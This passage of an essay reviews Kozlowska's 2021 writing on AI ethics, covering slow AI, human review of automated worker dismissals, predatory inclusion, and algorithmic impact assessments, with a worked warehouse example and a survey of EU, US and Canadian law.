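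Ratti's philosophical paper *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) describes two common criticisms of AI ethics. One is that it gives practitioners too little guidance for their daily work, and the other is that practitioners tend to adopt ready-made tools uncritically. Kozlowska's questions partly address the first criticism, because a developer can take them into a meeting. The second applies less to her questions than to a checklist, since nobody can answer "how heavy is the burden of ethical work on some versus others?" with a tick. But a hurried team can still give a vague one-sentence answer that is not much better.

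None of her three summaries describes a team that tried the questions, so they offer no evidence that asking them changes a product. Her Microsoft team's memo on Bing Image Creator had an uncertain effect, which suggests that asking may not be enough. Kozlowska asks developers to think about the power of everyone a system affects, but in these pieces she does not ask who inside the company can stop a release if the answers are bad.

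## Automated decisions about workers: her case for slower AI

In the spring of 2021, Kozlowska wrote more directly about who can stop an AI system. Three of her pieces for the column, dated between 4 April and 24 May, recommend specific restraints on AI, such as requiring a person to review a decision before it takes effect and giving an outside body the power to order changes. Many of her examples come from the workplace, where an automated decision can lead to someone losing their job.

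### Immediacy and slow AI

"Slow AI and The Culture of Speed" starts from a 2007 book by the sociologist John Tomlinson. He argues that the nineteenth century had a culture of mechanical speed, which communications technology has since turned into "immediacy". People now expect to reach information, goods and each other instantly and effortlessly, so the gap between wanting something and getting it seems to close. Tomlinson thinks this limits people's ideas of a good life, though he does not see it as simply bad.

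He does not discuss AI, but Kozlowska extends his idea to it. She argues that designers should consider which social processes an algorithm should speed up and which it should not. She is concerned with decisions that can change someone's life, including dismissal, medical diagnosis, bail and arrest. She does not want to slow everything down, and sees no reason why borrowing a library e-book should take five clicks.

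Her main example comes from *Fulfillment*, Alec MacGillis's book about Amazon. Amazon measured each warehouse worker's "time off task", and one of its lawyers wrote that the system automatically generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Kozlowska says Amazon fired hundreds of people this way, and that others struggled to find time to use the toilet.

When The Verge reported the lawyer's letter in 2019, Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. The letter and Amazon's statement are compatible if a dismissal goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in. Kozlowska recommends a different arrangement, a "human in the loop", where nothing happens until a person has reviewed and confirmed the output, so a worker would keep the job if a busy supervisor did nothing.

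Kozlowska accepts that automated scoring might remove a supervisor's bias from dismissals, but says this needs more research. Her objection is mainly about dignity and what happens to a workplace where an algorithm can fire anyone at any minute. Speed is less clearly the problem. Amazon's software would still have counted trips to the toilet if it had waited a month before dismissing someone. She does not separate the pace that software sets for workers, the time taken to decide about them and the lack of a person in the decision. Slowing the decision helps with the last two, but the employer has to change the target to change the pace of work.

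Her example of exam grading is more balanced. An automated grader saves a teacher time, which the teacher may spend with students, and it may be fairer to a student the teacher has always marked down. But the teacher no longer learns how the students write, and a student may see little point in working hard for a machine that cannot care about her progress. If the teacher read every essay and then compared marks with the machine's, the teacher would still learn how the students write, and the comparison might expose the teacher's bias. But this would defeat the purpose of buying the grader, which was to save time.

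Kozlowska also recommends "speed bumps" for ordinary users. A website might make people pause to consider what data it will collect before they consent, or prompt them to think before they post something they would not say in person. The consent screen is a version of the prominent notices she had wanted in 2018, and people may skip it just as easily. The prompt before posting is easier to defend because users have to think only for a moment about something they have just written.

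### Reviewers who approve everything

A human reviewer may simply approve whatever the system recommends. Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much "automation bias", and a manager reviewing dismissals also has practical reasons to approve them. Approval takes one click, but a manager who overturns a dismissal may have to explain why, and may get the blame if the worker does badly later. Kozlowska's version of review guards against some of this, because she wants reviewers to have time to interpret the result, consult other experts and override it. She does not say how much time they need or how a company would know that they had used it.

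Public information about this is poor even where a government has tried to provide it. In November 2025 Canada released a register of AI systems in its federal institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting features such as the intended users and coding the descriptions for what they revealed about human judgement. About 86% of the systems were for government employees. According to several entries, staff make the final decision, but the register gave little detail about human oversight. One of the tools, Fuzzy Search, gives border officers ranked name matches and security flags, and the register contains almost no detail on how officers review them. The researchers did not watch anyone at work, so the officers may be careful, but an outsider cannot tell.

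Das and colleagues also observe that such systems influence decisions earlier, by selecting which cases get attention. For example, a diligent manager who sees only the workers the software has flagged can correct a mistaken flag, but will not see the equally slow colleagues it missed, and so may not notice that the flags fall mostly on one group.

*Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (Brandusescu, 2025) makes the broader claim that many developers of large language models have increasingly sidelined human review, but it gives no figures to support this.

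### Race and digital platforms

Three weeks after the piece on speed, Kozlowska published *The Sociology of Race and Digital Society* (2021), which summarised work by the American sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom. In *Where Platform Capitalism and Racial Capitalism Meet* (2020), McMillan Cottom argued that research on race in digital society should treat internet technologies as a central part of the economy. Platform capitalism is an economy in which companies profit by owning the online services through which people trade and communicate. Racial capitalism is the theory that capitalism depends on and reproduces racial inequality.

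The two combine in what McMillan Cottom calls "predatory inclusion", giving marginalised people access to something that promises advancement, but on terms that exploit them. Kozlowska's example is the online degree, which in theory widens access to higher education. But for-profit colleges have drawn lower-income African-American women in particular into predatory loans, and students who default face serious consequences. She sees a similar pattern in gig work, where an app offers extra income to people who need it, often women, immigrants and people of colour, but with no benefits and little control over their hours. The platforms also keep their data private, which makes these terms hard for outsiders to study.

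Kozlowska thinks many of the remedies have to come from public policy, but she also gives developers advice for three stages of building a system. In training, they should test how a model affects different racial groups, because a driver can lose pay or the job if a ride-hailing app fails to recognise their face. The remedy may be a new dataset, but a company could make its model more accurate for Black drivers by taking photographs of Black people without their consent, which would be a form of predatory inclusion. She therefore asks developers to collect racially representative data with meaningful consent and fair payment.

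Kozlowska argues that any algorithm used in hiring, firing or performance reviews must at least be free of racial bias when it is deployed, and that a person should review its output. For systems that track drivers or warehouse workers, she also calls for notice and consent, limits on the data collected, and rights to object to automated processing and contest the resulting decisions. Consent is the weakest of these protections because a worker who needs the wages can hardly refuse.

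She also recognises that an unbiased system can be exploitative. A tracker that is equally strict with everyone will still burden people of colour most if they hold most of the warehouse jobs. She says the people building a system "should speak up" when no design can avoid racial or economic exploitation in the setting where it will be used. This is the closest she comes to telling developers to refuse work. She does not say whom they should tell, what they should do if managers ignore them or who would protect their jobs.

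### Impact assessments and who enforces them

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of how an automated system may affect people, usually done before anyone uses it. Kozlowska's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) summarised a study published a month earlier, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, in which Metcalf, Moss and colleagues compared proposals for such assessments with older kinds, including those for the environment and human rights.

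Canada's federal government has one of the best-known algorithmic impact assessments. Officials answer a questionnaire, which in 2024 had 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions include how high the stakes are and whether the effects are reversible. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains.

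Metcalf and colleagues first criticise assessments for measuring "impacts", which are only proxies for harm. An environmental assessment may record pollutants in a river without recording illness among the people who drink from it. Kozlowska illustrates the point with a company rule that a face recognition model's accuracy may differ by no more than 10% between groups. Suppose a ride-hailing app recognises 99% of older white men and 90% of young Black women. It meets the rule, but if it checks drivers' faces before every shift, a young Black woman who works ten shifts a week will fail the check about once a week. An older white man with the same schedule will fail about once in ten weeks. The rule does not account for her lost wages or what it is like to fail repeatedly.

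Kozlowska leaves out one of the study's two main examples, about Facebook, which she joined the following year. In 2018 a consulting firm assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees to Bangladesh. Metcalf and colleagues found that the firm's report mentioned genocide twice and did not mention the refugee crisis. The assessment and public pressure led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, but the assessment came after the harm, and no outside body could compel the company to do more.

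That lack of compulsion is the second criticism. Accountability needs someone to explain a system and a "forum" that can judge the explanation and order changes. A company that assesses itself both explains and judges, and may gradually define for itself which effects are acceptable. For example, under the second version of Microsoft's responsible AI standard, which came out after Kozlowska's piece, every AI system gets an impact assessment and then a review under the company's own compliance procedures, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023).

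Kozlowska agreed with both criticisms. She called assessments "a great immediate intervention" but thought they might fall short without robust accountability. She also said it was too early to tell how common or effective they would become.

Later evidence mostly supports her caution. Canada requires federal institutions to publish their assessments, yet Das and colleagues cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools (about 12) had a public one. The figure is not a compliance rate, because the requirement covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, and many tools do neither. Existing systems also had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). But Das and colleagues saw few completed assessments among the systems in the 2025 register.

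Assessments can also come late. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliament that the only available assessment of ArriveCAN, the government's app for travellers entering the country, came a year and a half after launch. The government was also supposed to repeat the assessment after significant updates, but the witness said it had not, and that one update had caused a serious glitch.

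Assessments can still change a project. San José, in California, had planned to use cameras to detect "vehicle blight", lived-in vehicles and homeless encampments. The city redirected the pilot to road safety after residents put that first in an assessment and the pilot received some critical press coverage. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* reports the case but adds that assessments rarely require organisations to act on the findings. Publishing assessments can also help. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand automated systems that affect clients' cases.

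Audits provide the best evidence that outside pressure works. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested commercial face analysis systems a year after an audit had publicly criticised several of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the companies named in the first audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while a company not named in it had made no such improvement. The comparison involves only a few companies, but it fits Kozlowska's view that firms act more readily when someone outside is checking.

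### A system that flags warehouse workers

Her recommendations are easier to compare in a single hypothetical case. A warehouse has 800 workers, and its software counts any gap of more than five minutes between scans as time off task. Workers who spend more than 40 minutes off task in a shift three times in a month go on a list for dismissal. This month 60 workers are on the list, including a woman whose scanner keeps losing its connection at the far end of the building.

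With a human in the loop, the worker keeps her job until a manager approves the dismissal. Whether this review saves her job depends on how much time the manager has. A manager with two hours to review 60 names has two minutes for each, which is enough to confirm that she went over the limit but not to ask about her scanner. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 20 hours, or half a working week. The company could test the review by adding a few cases it knows are mistaken and counting how many the manager catches.

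The right to contest the decision would help her more directly, if she can see the log. Her need for the log conflicts with Kozlowska's advice to collect as little data as possible, because a company that deleted the detailed log every night would also delete the proof that the scanner had failed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the log until the appeal deadline has passed and bar managers from using it for anything except appeals.

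A test for racial bias might show that the list includes 24 of the warehouse's 200 Black women (12%) and 36 of the other 600 workers (6%). A reviewer looking at one name at a time would not see this difference. Supervisors might be causing it by sending Black women to the far aisles more often. If so, the company would need to change how it assigns work rather than retrain the software.

None of these measures helps a worker who stays off the list by skipping toilet breaks. She never appears in the dismissal figures, so a developer would learn about her only by talking to workers, ideally during an impact assessment before launch. The company could then exclude breaks from the count, or use the data to find faulty scanners instead of to dismiss workers. If it refused, Kozlowska's remaining advice to the developers would be to speak up.

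### What the law requires

How much of this the law requires depends on where the warehouse is. In the European Union, the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, which would include dismissal. It allows exceptions, for example where a contract makes such a decision necessary, but the worker can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Adding a token human reviewer may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber removed drivers it accused of fraud.

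The EU's AI Act goes further by classing systems that monitor workers or inform dismissals as high-risk. Employers must tell workers about these systems and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Article 27 of the Act also requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, calls for public participation and for authorities that can intervene before harm occurs. But Article 27 mainly covers public bodies and companies providing public services, so it probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary private warehouse.

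No general federal rule in the United States requires a person to review an automated dismissal. California comes closest to addressing Kozlowska's Amazon example. Since 2022 it has prohibited warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. Unlike human review, this regulates the pace of work. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will also require many businesses to notify workers before using technology that replaces human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. A business can avoid these duties by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

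New York City requires employers to publish summaries of bias audits for certain hiring and promotion tools, but not for dismissal tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that few employers had published the summaries by 2024, and that their methods varied widely.

Canada's rules are stricter for the government than for private employers. Since 2023 the federal directive on automated decisions has covered internal services, so it could apply to a department that used such software on its own staff, but it does not bind a private warehouse. A bill to regulate AI more generally died in 2025. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) describes a series of missed opportunities that delayed it too long. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a privacy bill from June 2026 does not cover AI as such but would impose some duties on organisations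 that automate decisions.

Brandusescu wants impact assessments to be mandatory for every company operating in Canada, with independent oversight because no company should be presumed trustworthy. The warehouse's owner would then have to assess the software. But federal departments have had to do such assessments for years and have published few, so a regulator would also need the staff and power to check what companies had done.
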